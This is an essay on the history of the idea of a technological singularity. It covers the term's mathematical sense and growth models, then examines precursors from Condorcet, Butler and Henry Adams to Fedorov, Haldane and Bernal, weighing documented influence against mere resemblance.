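# Where the idea of a technological singularity came from

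## What the singularity is, and what counts as a source of it

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress becomes so fast, or so far beyond human minds, that human affairs as we know them end. In the most familiar version, people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, the machine designs a better one, and before long nothing important depends on human thought. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, did the most to attach the name to the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the singularity by 2045, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that we were already in it.

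These people do not all mean the same thing by "singularity". AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to the risks of advanced AI, says that writers have used the term inconsistently and that researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) no longer use it much. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature, one of them nearly the opposite of the rest. The origin of the idea therefore depends a good deal on which meaning one has in mind.

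### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, such as by having no value or no slope. The function 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it has no value at x = 0, because no number multiplied by zero gives one. Functions usually grow without limit near a singularity, but they don't have to. A curve with a sharp corner has a definite height at the corner but no definite slope, and mathematicians count that as a singularity too.

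Physicists use the word in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in spacetime itself. On the most common definition, the path of a falling object ends after a finite time and cannot be extended. A typical black hole has a singularity at its centre, surrounded at some distance by the event horizon. NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy* explains that even light cannot escape from inside this boundary, so an outside observer can learn nothing about events there. An astronaut who fell through the horizon would notice nothing odd at that moment, but distant observers would see her slow down and seem to hang there for ever.

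Most talk about the technological singularity is about a horizon, because people worry that they cannot see past it. In replies to critics in 1998, Vinge said he had wanted the idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He did not claim that anything becomes infinite, and he thought the hint of infinity was probably the worst thing about the name. In *Singularity*, a message to an internet mailing list, Vinge (1998) even agreed that someone who became more than human would properly regard the change as a horizon. He kept "singularity" because "horizon" reminded him of past technical changes that flexible human minds had absorbed, and he expected something more like the gap between a chimpanzee and a person. He also doubted that someone who went through the change would still be the same person.

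Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that the metaphor came from black holes rather than mathematics. That fits Vinge's imagery fairly well, though Vinge himself supposed that physics had taken the word from mathematics. But it fits the earliest known use badly. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which his colleague John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, and Ulam's sentence doesn't mention black holes.

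### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

*Machines of Loving Grace* traces the name to a function that has usually "shot off toward infinity", and then describes Kurzweil's trend as exponential. These descriptions are inconsistent, because exponential growth does not reach infinity at any date.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that doubles every 10 years is 1,024 times its original size after a century and roughly 10³⁰ times after a millennium, which is enormous but still finite. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … years. This sum approaches 20 but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years, and the quantity passes any bound before year 20. A smooth curve through these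 doublings is 20/(20 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. Like 1/x, it has a denominator that reaches zero, in this case at year 20.

| Year | Doubling every 10 years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no value |

The two columns are hard to tell apart for the first ten years, and the exponential is slightly ahead at year 5. This makes it hard to predict the future from a graph.

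Sandberg gives one equation that covers both cases:

X′ = gXᵠ

X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a positive constant, and the exponent φ describes how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date (the right-hand column of the table has φ = 2). If φ is below 1, knowledge keeps growing, but more slowly than an exponential. The formula therefore predicts a singularity only if doubling the stock of knowledge more than doubles the speed at which new knowledge arrives. Sandberg complains that economists tend to choose equations that rule out the explosive case. His objection seems fair, because a model that predicts infinity for a physical quantity must fail near that date but can still describe growth well for a long time before it.

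A well-known argument holds that computers would bring infinite change in finite time. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes it from a 1996 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. The argument starts from the premise that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are AI programs running on those same computers, their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. This assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the one before and that computers have no physical limit. Hutter, a computer scientist, thinks physics will probably rule out a true infinity, but he adds that present computers are so far below the limits that merely approaching them would transform the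 world. He therefore keeps the word "singularity" for infinite change in finite time and uses "explosion" for a very rapid rise that stays finite.

Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among his nine meanings of "singularity" and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. The word has nonetheless led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

The logistic curve is at the other extreme. It starts out looking exponential, bends in the middle and levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might grow this way if the universe holds a limited number of useful facts. An old FAQ from the extropians, a mostly libertarian group of Californian technology enthusiasts, gave a definition unlike the other eight, putting the singularity at the bend, where progress is fastest and about to slow down.

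### Three claims under one name

In a short post, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

He associates the accelerating change view with Kurzweil. On this view, technology helps to make technology, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. People who expect the next few decades to resemble the last few will therefore be wrong. The strong version adds that the acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which can be used to predict when a given invention, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

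Vinge's version of the singularity is a prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky calls the "Event Horizon". Humans have been the most intelligent things on the planet for a hundred thousand years and have produced all progress so far. On this view, once something more intelligent exists, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can know what such a mind will do without being equally clever, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable. For example, to know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move, you must play chess as well as it does.

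Another idea is the intelligence explosion, which goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and which Yudkowsky himself favoured. Minds produce technology, and if technology starts to produce better minds, the process feeds itself. The strong claim requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to about ten in all before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process can continue indefinitely, and the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements.

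The core claims are compatible, but the strong ones conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, through the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. This contradicts the strong prediction horizon, because it forecasts the work of minds that humans supposedly cannot outguess. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because the doubling time is based on the work of human engineers, and the new engineers would be much faster. Yudkowsky stops there, but the strong intelligence explosion also conflicts with the strong prediction horizon, because saying that a machine will keep improving itself until it reaches physical limits predicts quite a lot about it.

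The prediction horizon looks to me like the weakest of the strong claims, because a player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still be fairly sure that it will beat him. Vinge partly conceded this in 1998. He called the mild form, on which progress after superhuman intelligence would be different in kind and harder to understand, "still very credible", but admitted that he had only intuitions and no decisive argument for the strong form.

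Vinge also fits less neatly into one school than Yudkowsky's scheme implies. He opens his 1993 essay with accelerating progress and uses the trend in computer hardware to set a date. He then describes intelligent machines creating still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, and only afterward says that our models must be discarded. These claims are consistent because he extrapolates only up to the point where he says the models fail.

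Eden thinks the disagreements are smaller than they look, and that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. That is roughly right for recent writers, but some accounts include only two of the three. Eden's own example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to call the result a discontinuity. Von Neumann's remark, in Ulam's version, includes acceleration and discontinuity but no superhuman mind, as Vinge pointed out when he quoted it. Keeping the parts separate is more useful for tracing where the idea came from, because an early writer may have supplied one without ever thinking of the others.

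### Influence or resemblance

*17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) presents the idea's history in a common form, as a list of quotations in rough order of date. The list begins in 1847 with R. Thornton, editor of the periodical *Primitive Expounder*, who was worried about the effect of mechanical calculators on schoolchildren. Thornton asked whether such machines, once perfected, might find a way to remedy all their own defects and then grind out ideas that no mortal could follow. His question included both self-improvement and something very like the prediction horizon, more than a century before Good.

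Nothing in the list suggests that Good or Vinge had read Thornton. Someone who looks at a calculating machine and wonders where it will lead can reach the same idea independently. People also compile such lists when they already know the later idea, and they search two centuries of print for sentences that match it. They will find some whether or not those sentences had any influence, so the resemblance cannot also serve as evidence of a connection.

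It therefore helps to separate documented influences from precursors. A documented influence is a source that a later writer cites or can be shown to have read or discussed. A precursor is an earlier writer who had a similar idea, but nobody has shown such a link. Vinge's 1993 essay provides some of the strongest documentation, because he quotes Ulam's report and Good's definition at length and says where he thinks each of them stopped short. Danaylov's list contains another solid link, since Alan Turing's 1951 passage about machines taking control mentions Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

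The test has to be applied to pairs of writers, taking dates into account. Hutter cites the 1847 text, so one could call Thornton a documented influence on him. But Hutter was writing in 2012, with Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all in his bibliography, and he cites Thornton as a historical curiosity. Similarly, the reading list in a 2005 talk by Vinge shows what he had read by then, but not what he knew when he first used the word "singularity".

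Missing citations are weaker evidence. Sandberg credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing Yudkowsky's three-part grouping in 1998, but Yudkowsky's post does not mention him. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both commented in the 1998 discussion in which Vinge replied to his critics, so Yudkowsky could have picked up the idea there. He may also have worked it out himself. The post alone suggests that Bostrom was a precursor rather than a source, but the evidence is weak.

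Possible sources lie in five fields, and each presents a different difficulty. Mathematics supplied the word and the hyperbolic curve, but the people who fitted such curves to real data may have had little to do with the people who worried about intelligent machines. Vinge's 2005 list includes a paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette that finds a finite-time singularity in world population and economic figures, and he notes that they came to it "from a very different direction". The links are much better documented in computing, where the harder question is whether the arguments about self-improving machines and hardware trends are any good.

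In philosophy, Sandberg lists the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin among the proponents of one version of the singularity, although Teilhard died in 1955, three years before Ulam put the word into print. Someone linked him to the idea later, so it matters who had read him and when. For political ideology, the question is whether movements such as the extropians changed what the singularity meant or mostly brought it a larger audience.

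Fiction is the hardest kind of source to trace, because stories rarely have footnotes. Vinge suspected that science-fiction writers noticed the problem first, because their job was to imagine the far future in detail and they found they no longer could. His own story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence, came out in 1966, seventeen years before the magazine piece in which, according to Danaylov, he introduced the term.

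## Progress and machine evolution from Condorcet to Henry Adams, 1794–1909

Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary politician, wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from arrest during the Terror. He died in prison in 1794, before it was published. Nine of its ten chapters cover the past. In the tenth, he predicts the future and argues fairly carefully that progress makes further progress easier.

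Condorcet starts with the objection that knowledge accumulates while the mind's capacity stays the same, so scholars might one day need all their powers just to learn what their predecessors knew. He answers, in the translation reprinted by the Online Library of Liberty, that knowledge becomes easier to learn as it grows, because people gather scattered facts under general laws and find short proofs of things that only the best minds could once follow. He says a young man leaving school in the 1790s might know more of the principles of mathematics than Newton did.

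Scientific progress improves teaching, and better teaching produces more scientists, who speed up science in a feedback loop. Condorcet thought that even in the most enlightened countries, scarcely one in fifty naturally talented people got the schooling they needed. Teaching them all could therefore produce up to fifty times as many scientists. He wanted both girls and boys to be taught. He also hoped for tables that would show the connections between facts at a glance, and for a universal language of symbols that would make mistakes in any science almost impossible.

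Some of these gains can happen only once. After every talented child has gone to school, the loop depends on knowledge becoming still easier to learn. Condorcet gives good reasons to think that existing knowledge helps produce more, but no reason to put the exponent in Sandberg's growth equation above 1, as a singularity would require.

Up to this point Condorcet assumes that human abilities stay the same. He then asks whether they might improve too. Better medicine, food and housing would lengthen life until people died only from accidents or slow decay. They would not become immortal, but the natural span of life might increase indefinitely. Condorcet explains that this could mean either that the span approaches a limit without ever reaching it, or that it eventually exceeds any given number of years, and he says nobody knows which. Nothing becomes infinite at a particular date in either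 case.

Condorcet also suggests that parents pass on the bodily basis of their mental powers, and that education might improve that basis. This is the closest he comes to the idea of an intelligence explosion, because well-taught parents would have cleverer children, who could presumably improve teaching again. He offers it only as a conjecture, and it depends on children inheriting the effects of their parents' schooling, a kind of inheritance that biologists have since rejected.

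The chapter also contains a hint of the prediction horizon. In a modern English version, *The Future Progress of the Human Mind*, Condorcet asks whether population will one day outgrow the food supply. He answers that nobody can say, because by then people will have knowledge "that we cannot even imagine". He adds that if there is a limit, people will have learned by then to have fewer children rather than fill the earth with unhappy ones.

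### The jury theorem as a model of an explosion

In *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, Prasad (2019) argues that Condorcet was the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically. The mathematics, now called his jury theorem, comes from his 1785 essay on majority decisions.

Suppose n people vote on whether a statement is true, where n is odd. Each is right with the same probability p, and their judgments are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

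P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, it approaches 0, and a large assembly becomes almost certain to be wrong.

| Voters | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
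| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.999% | under 0.001% |

Prasad connects this to the *Sketch*. A group that is right more often can run better schools, which raise p. It can also develop better technology, which improves health and raises n. Both changes make the group more reliable, and the cycle repeats. Even if food limits the population, p can keep rising. Prasad thinks this explains much of Condorcet's politics, such as his support for universal education and equal rights. Condorcet also wanted people to vote by post, because factions that form in large meetings destroy the independence that the theorem requires.

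This plausibly explains why Condorcet trusted democracies to make progress, but I don't think it models an explosion. Prasad calls the limit at P = 1 "Condorcet's singularity", but a probability that levels off at 1 behaves in nearly the opposite way to a quantity that grows without bound. Going from 11 voters to 101 adds more than 20 percentage points to the probability, going from 101 to 1,001 adds about two, and further voters add almost nothing. The formula also doesn't include time, so it can't show whether progress speeds up.

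P measures reliability on one question, but the number of questions people have answered can grow forever, and Condorcet believed that the stock of truths could always increase. The theorem, however, contributes little to this growth. Replacing a single judge who is right 60% of the time with an infallible assembly raises the number of correct answers per hundred questions from 60 to 100, and this can't happen twice. Any lasting acceleration has to come from the loop between science and schooling, for which Condorcet wrote no equation.

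Condorcet says in the *Sketch* that his proofs will gain force when he develops them in "the work itself", a much larger book that he did not live to finish. In a note to his translation of Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (2004), Keith Michael Baker reports that the collected works of 1847–49 include substantial fragments of this larger book. Prasad cites no proof from these fragments, and he says that the *Sketch* was published without the proofs Condorcet intended.

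Prasad's other claims hold up better. Condorcet did think history was accelerating, and he predicted longer lives and better minds, as Kurzweil would two centuries later. Prasad counts this as an intelligence explosion because he defines the term very broadly, as accelerating knowledge and technology that radically change humanity. I. J. Good's version requires a machine that can design better machines, whereas the machines in Condorcet's tenth chapter are looms and other labour-saving tools.

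Thomas Malthus wrote his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) partly as a reply to Condorcet. But Prasad, Condorcet's strongest advocate, describes the later contributions of von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil as independent, and offers no evidence that any of them had read Condorcet on progress. Prasad's account therefore supports calling Condorcet a precursor rather than an influence on them.

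### Butler's evolving machines

Condorcet assumed that people would stay in charge of their tools, but Samuel Butler, an English writer who spent four years in New Zealand, did not. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, Butler got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. In late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue for and against Darwin's theory in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 the same paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

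Butler begins by comparing a simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. Machines had advanced from one to the other with "gigantic strides", while animals and plants changed slowly. He then suggests that machines evolve by a kind of natural selection based on their usefulness to people, who keep and copy the designs that serve them and drop the others. In his account, watches descended this way from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction.

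Butler's argument doesn't require machines to want anything, because people improve them for their own reasons. In particular, people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which Butler thinks will be to machines what intellect has been to us. He predicts that in the course of ages we will become the inferior species. He expects the machines to treat us about as well as we treat horses and dogs, since they will need us to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He notes that machines already help to make other machines, but he thinks the day when they reproduce without us is very remote.

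Butler writes that every day more people spend their lives tending machines. He concludes that we should destroy every machine at once, and says that if this is impossible, it proves we are already slaves.

The letter contains two ideas that later became important: that people are building their own successors, and that they could lose control gradually, through dependence, without any rebellion. It does not describe an intelligence explosion. Humans make all the improvements, and Butler imagines machines producing more of their own kind rather than cleverer ones. He also gives no date.

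He enlarged the letter in 1865 for a paper called the *Reasoner*, then turned it into the machine chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel is about an imaginary country whose people destroyed most of their machinery after reading a learned treatise, which the narrator translates. Its author argues that animal life need not be the last stage, since fire was once "the end of all things", and rocks and water were later. He also argues that machines' having little consciousness now does not guarantee that they will never develop it. He sorts machines into genera and species and looks for connecting links that would show common descent, as a naturalist would.

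In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show how easy it is to make an absurd proposition plausible. Later that year he told Darwin that the second edition would make clear that he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

Butler had a reason to play it down, because readers had taken the chapters as mockery of the *Origin*. Osborne writes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man* that Darwin was offended. If so, he can't have been deeply offended. The Darwin Correspondence Project notes that, according to Emma Darwin's diary, Butler visited the family's house on 19 May, eight days after he wrote to explain himself.

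The text mostly supports Butler's account. He claims that failing to destroy the machines would prove we are their slaves. This is a trick, since it leaves no possible evidence against him, and it reads like a parody of clever reasoning. But in a preface to a later edition of *Erewhon*, he recalls a second newspaper article that treated machines "from a different point of view". This eventually led him to the theory of heredity in *Life and Habit*, which he believed to be "quite sound". He was probably joking about the conclusion, but he was quite interested in the comparison between machines and organisms.

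Whether or not Butler was sincere, his influence is the best documented of the writers in this period, because Turing cited *Erewhon* in 1951 when he discussed machines taking control. An online essay with the same title as Butler's letter, *darwin among the machines*, notes that the historian Lewis Mumford discussed the letter in a 1970 book, and George Dyson named his 1997 history of machine intelligence after it. In August 1999, Fineman (1999) posted a chapter of *Erewhon* to the extropians' mailing list under the title *The Book of the Machines (Butler)*. The posting shows that people in these circles read Butler, but not that they got the idea of the singularity from him, since Vinge had by then been writing about it for sixteen years.

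### Adams's law of acceleration

Henry Adams, an American historian and grandson of President John Quincy Adams, tried to calculate when future changes would happen, which neither Condorcet nor Butler had done. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904 in his autobiography, he proposed measuring society's progress by its use of coal.

Adams estimated that the useful power obtained from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Part of this came from better engines, which by 1900 were getting three to four times as much power from each ton as in 1840. The tonnage must therefore have grown only 16 to 21 times, doubling about every 14 or 15 years. Exponential growth seems reasonable as a rough description of one industry over sixty years.

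Adams was much less careful when he went beyond coal. He took an ocean steamer of 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halved the figure for each decade before that, which gave 234 horsepower for 1835. The division is correct, but he didn't compare the result with a real ship of 1835. For the eighteenth century, before his figures began, he proposed a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, and said it hardly mattered which.

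Adams then changed the law, writing that for convenience one might suppose that the force acting on the human mind in one century is the square of the force in the century before. Starting from 2, this gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the next four centuries. Such growth is far faster than exponential, though still finite in every century. His coal figures don't support it, because they show a constant doubling time and squaring requires a shrinking one. Adams hardly claimed that they did, and said that "any other formula would do as well".

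Adams concluded that if progress continued at the rate since 1800, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would think in complexities that no earlier mind could imagine. Such a person would be "a sort of God" compared with anything nature had made before. Adams saw little point in trying to educate the people of 2000, because his own generation could not know what they would need. This is close to Vinge's prediction horizon, except that the new minds belong to Americans educated by new forces rather than to a superhuman machine.

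Adams also rejected the expectation, which he associated with the philosopher John Stuart Mill, that growth would soon give way to a long stationary period. He said that a law of nature would not relax to suit human convenience. Still, he admitted that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth. This pattern amounts to a logistic curve.

### The rule of phase

Adams went further in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 and published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He borrowed the title from the physicist Willard Gibbs, whose phase rule concerns the conditions under which forms of matter such as ice, water and steam can exist together. Adams supposed that human thought was a kind of substance that also passed through phases. He replaced pressure with the attraction of nature's forces, and temperature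 with acceleration. When these and the volume of thought reached a critical point, thought would change direction as suddenly as water turns to steam.

Adams took as certain one such change, Europeans' move from religious to mechanical explanations of the world between about 1500 and 1700. He dated the fully formed Mechanical Phase from 1600, so if it ended in 1900, it lasted 300 years. He then assumed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. The Electric Phase would therefore last √300, or about 17 years, and end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last √17.5, or roughly four years, and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, he said, the end would come in about 2025.

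Adams's arithmetic is right, apart from some harmless rounding, but his answer depends heavily on when the Mechanical Phase ended, which he did not know. He suggested that one might date its end to around 1870, when the dynamo came into use, or wait another fifty or a hundred years to see.

| End of Mechanical Phase | Length in years | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
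| 1870 | 270 | 16.4 | 4.1 | about 1890 |
| 1900 | 300 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1921 |
| 1950 | 350 | 18.7 | 4.3 | 1973 |
| 2000 | 400 | 20.0 | 4.5 | about 2025 |

Adams did not work out the first of these cases, which would have put the limit of thought almost two decades before he wrote the essay. The formula puts the end 20 to 25 years after whatever date one chooses for the end of the Mechanical Phase, so the date of 2025 follows from that choice, though it may impress readers who remember the state of AI in that year.

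The square root has no support either. Adams justified it by pointing to the "law of squares" in gravity and electricity, where the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance between them. That relation has no bearing on how long one historical period lasts compared with the next. Gibbs's rule doesn't help, because it concerns equilibrium and doesn't specify how long changes take, and Adams conceded that Gibbs's phase "was not the Phase of History".

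Worse, the square root of a length of time depends on the units used, and a real law of history could not. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the Electric Phase would last five years instead of 17. Three hundred years is also three centuries, whose square root is about 1.73 centuries, so the same phase would last about 173 years.

Even when the phases are measured in years, the rule doesn't lead to an end. Repeated square roots of 300 give 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2, approaching 1 rather than 0, so the Ethereal Phase would be followed by endless further phases, each longer than a year. Adams stopped at 1921 because he believed that thinking about the ether was really thinking about thought, and that nothing lay beyond it. Physicists then supposed that the ether was an invisible medium filling space, but they have since abandoned the idea.

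Going backward, the rule requires a Religious Phase of 90,000 years (300²). This was Adams's best piece of evidence, since he said few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years for the age of human thought. But another step back gives a phase of animal instinct lasting 8.1 billion years (90,000²), which is longer than the Earth has existed.

Adams was not sure that the end would be an explosion. Thought might instead subside into a long stationary period, the outcome he had dismissed in 1904, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change of a worm into a butterfly. He described all this as guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing" and left it to physicists to find the real formula. Burich (1987), in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*, explains that in 1910 Adams applied the law that usable energy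 always runs down, and offered the disorder of modern civilisation as evidence that the decay was well under way. Burich calls these efforts "amateur scientific dalliances".

Despite its faults, the 1909 essay combines more parts of the later idea than anything in Condorcet or Butler: a curve fitted to technical progress, ever shorter stages, a calculated date, and a break beyond which thought either stops or becomes something else. It has no intelligent machines. Adams credited the idea of historical phases to the French thinkers Turgot and Auguste Comte, and did not mention Condorcet in either the chapter or the essay. Vinge did not mention Adams in 1993. People interested in the singularity seem to have adopted Adams as a precursor afterward.

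## Cosmic evolution and the remaking of humanity, 1900s–1950s

Henry Adams believed that thought was passing through ever shorter phases, but he wasn't sure where it was going. Several writers of the next half-century were more confident. They held that evolution had a direction, that mind was its most important product, and that people could now take charge of evolution.

### Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky

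Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, thought humanity's one common task was to bring back everyone who had ever died. His followers published his papers in 1906 and 1913 as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. His argument was mainly moral. Each generation receives its life and most of its knowledge from its ancestors, then buries them and enjoys the results. Condorcet, in hiding, took comfort in the happiness of people not yet born, but Fedorov thought such progress wronged the dead. The living could right this wrong only by giving life back to them. He wanted armies to stop fighting and work on controlling the weather, ending famine, and eventually gathering and reassembling the scattered particles of the dead. The Earth would be too small for all these people, so they would have to settle other worlds.

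As a teenager, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky read in the library where Fedorov worked, and Fedorov found books for him. Tsiolkovsky later became a provincial schoolteacher, and in 1903 he published the basic mathematics of rocket flight. He believed that all matter had some capacity for feeling, and that advanced life should therefore spread through the universe and make it happier. According to his friend Alexander Chizhevsky, he expected people to eventually turn into a form of radiation.

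The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky helped spread the word "noosphere", from the Greek for mind. The word originated in Paris in the 1920s, where he lectured on the biosphere, the part of the Earth that contains life. In a 1945 article, Vernadsky credited the word to the French philosopher Édouard Le Roy, who had developed the idea with his friend Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. For Vernadsky, the noosphere was the biosphere at the stage when human thought and work become a geological force. For example, people were producing large amounts of metallic aluminium, which hardly exists in nature. He admitted that it was unclear how thought, which isn't a form of energy, could change matter.

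Vernadsky's connection with Teilhard is well documented, but Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky seem to have anticipated the idea of the singularity rather than influenced it. Russian writers attached the name "cosmism" to these thinkers only in the 1970s. The first book-length English selection from Fedorov came out in 1990, seven years after Vinge began writing about the singularity.

### Haldane's artificial wombs

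In February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society. *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924) begins with a battle he remembered from 1915, in which the shell-bursts seemed to be the real combatants and the men their servants. He asks whether Samuel Butler was right that people would become parasites on their machines. This documents Butler's influence on him, but Haldane soon drops the subject of machines. He thought that physics would mostly let people own more, travel more and communicate more, and that even this had a limit. Because nothing travels faster than light, two people on opposite sides of the Earth could never be fully present to each other in less than about a twenty-fourth of a second.

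He expected far more from biology, and described it through an imaginary student essay written 150 years later. In the essay, scientists produce the first child grown outside a womb in 1951. By 1968 France is producing 60,000 a year, and eventually fewer than 30% of British children are "born of woman". An ovary kept alive in fluid yields an egg a month for up to twenty years, and 90% can be fertilised. One woman could therefore have about 216 children over twenty years, and fewer than 6,000 ovaries could supply France's 60,000 a year. According to the essay, each generation is better than the last, in everything from music to honesty, because only a small number of superior men and women become parents.

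This is eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Haldane mocked the eugenists of his day, describing their ideal official as a mixture of policeman, priest and procurer. But his imaginary student accepts their main premise, that civilisation would have collapsed because "less desirable" people were having more children. Haldane offers no evidence for this.

His political views made him confident that research would continue. He thought capitalists would protect scientists because their work was profitable, competing nations needed them, and the Labour Party might treat biologists even better. He was less sure that people would use the results well, and said that the outlook was hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers". He thought disaster might force people to make that adjustment. He believed the chemists and engineers who made modern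 war so destructive had done more for international government than centuries of idealists.

### Bernal's compound minds

J. D. Bernal, a young Cambridge crystallographer, thought Haldane's method was too slow. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal (1929) argued that surgery could overcome limits of flesh and blood that breeding never could. He said that a civilised worker lives mainly by thinking, yet his limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in his food. Bernal imagined a physiologist who breaks his neck and has to give up either his body or his life. Experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive on its own, so surgeons might do the same for him and connect his nerves to instruments. If he found this life tolerable, healthy people might later choose it too.

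People would spend their first 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder, where a machine would supply it with blood. The person could connect telescopes, microphones, chemical sensors or distant mechanical arms as needed.

Bernal reasoned that if a nerve can be joined to electrical apparatus, it can also be joined to someone else's brain, by wire or radio. People would at first use such links to work together, then leave them on, until several brains functioned as one mind. A single brain might last three hundred or even a thousand years, but a compound mind could live indefinitely, because each member would pass its memories to the others before it died. Members would also specialise, and some would look after the rest.

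Bernal came close to describing an intelligence explosion. He expected transformed people to take control of the medical profession and direct the machines that carried out the operations, which would put better minds in charge of making better minds. He also expected the changes to come at ever shorter intervals, but he didn't connect this with the feedback loop or ask how fast the loop could run.

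Bernal did consider that progress might slow down, because science becomes more complicated as it goes deeper and the supply of people clever enough to advance it might fall behind. In Sandberg's growth equation, this would lower the exponent. Bernal's only answer was that nature had usually turned out simpler than it looked. He was more worried that people might lose interest and settle for a pleasant life of eating, singing and making love. He gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance.

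Bernal thought that at the end of the process minds might become clouds of atoms communicating by radiation, and finally turn into light. What followed was "out of sight", something like a prediction horizon. The idea of minds turning into light resembles Tsiolkovsky's radiant humanity, but Bernal can't have taken it from Chizhevsky's account of that, which appeared decades later.

According to Verso Books' *Red Scientist*, Bernal wrote the book before and while he was becoming a Marxist. His politics mattered most to his view of who would be transformed. He thought a capitalist state would never let a scientific institution become rich and powerful enough to run such experiments, so the world would probably need a "complete proletarian dictatorship" first. In a Soviet state safe from attack, scientific institutions would gradually become the government. Scientists, technicians and people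 who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, could then remake themselves, while everyone else lived in comfort and perfect docility.

Bernal saw two obstacles to this split. Scientists felt loyal to the rest of humanity, and they needed a large, educated population from which to recruit talent. He expected both to weaken. If the two kinds of human then competed for room, the new humans might reduce the numbers of the old. Or the new humans might move into space and keep the Earth as a "human zoo", so well run that its inhabitants would not notice they were in one.

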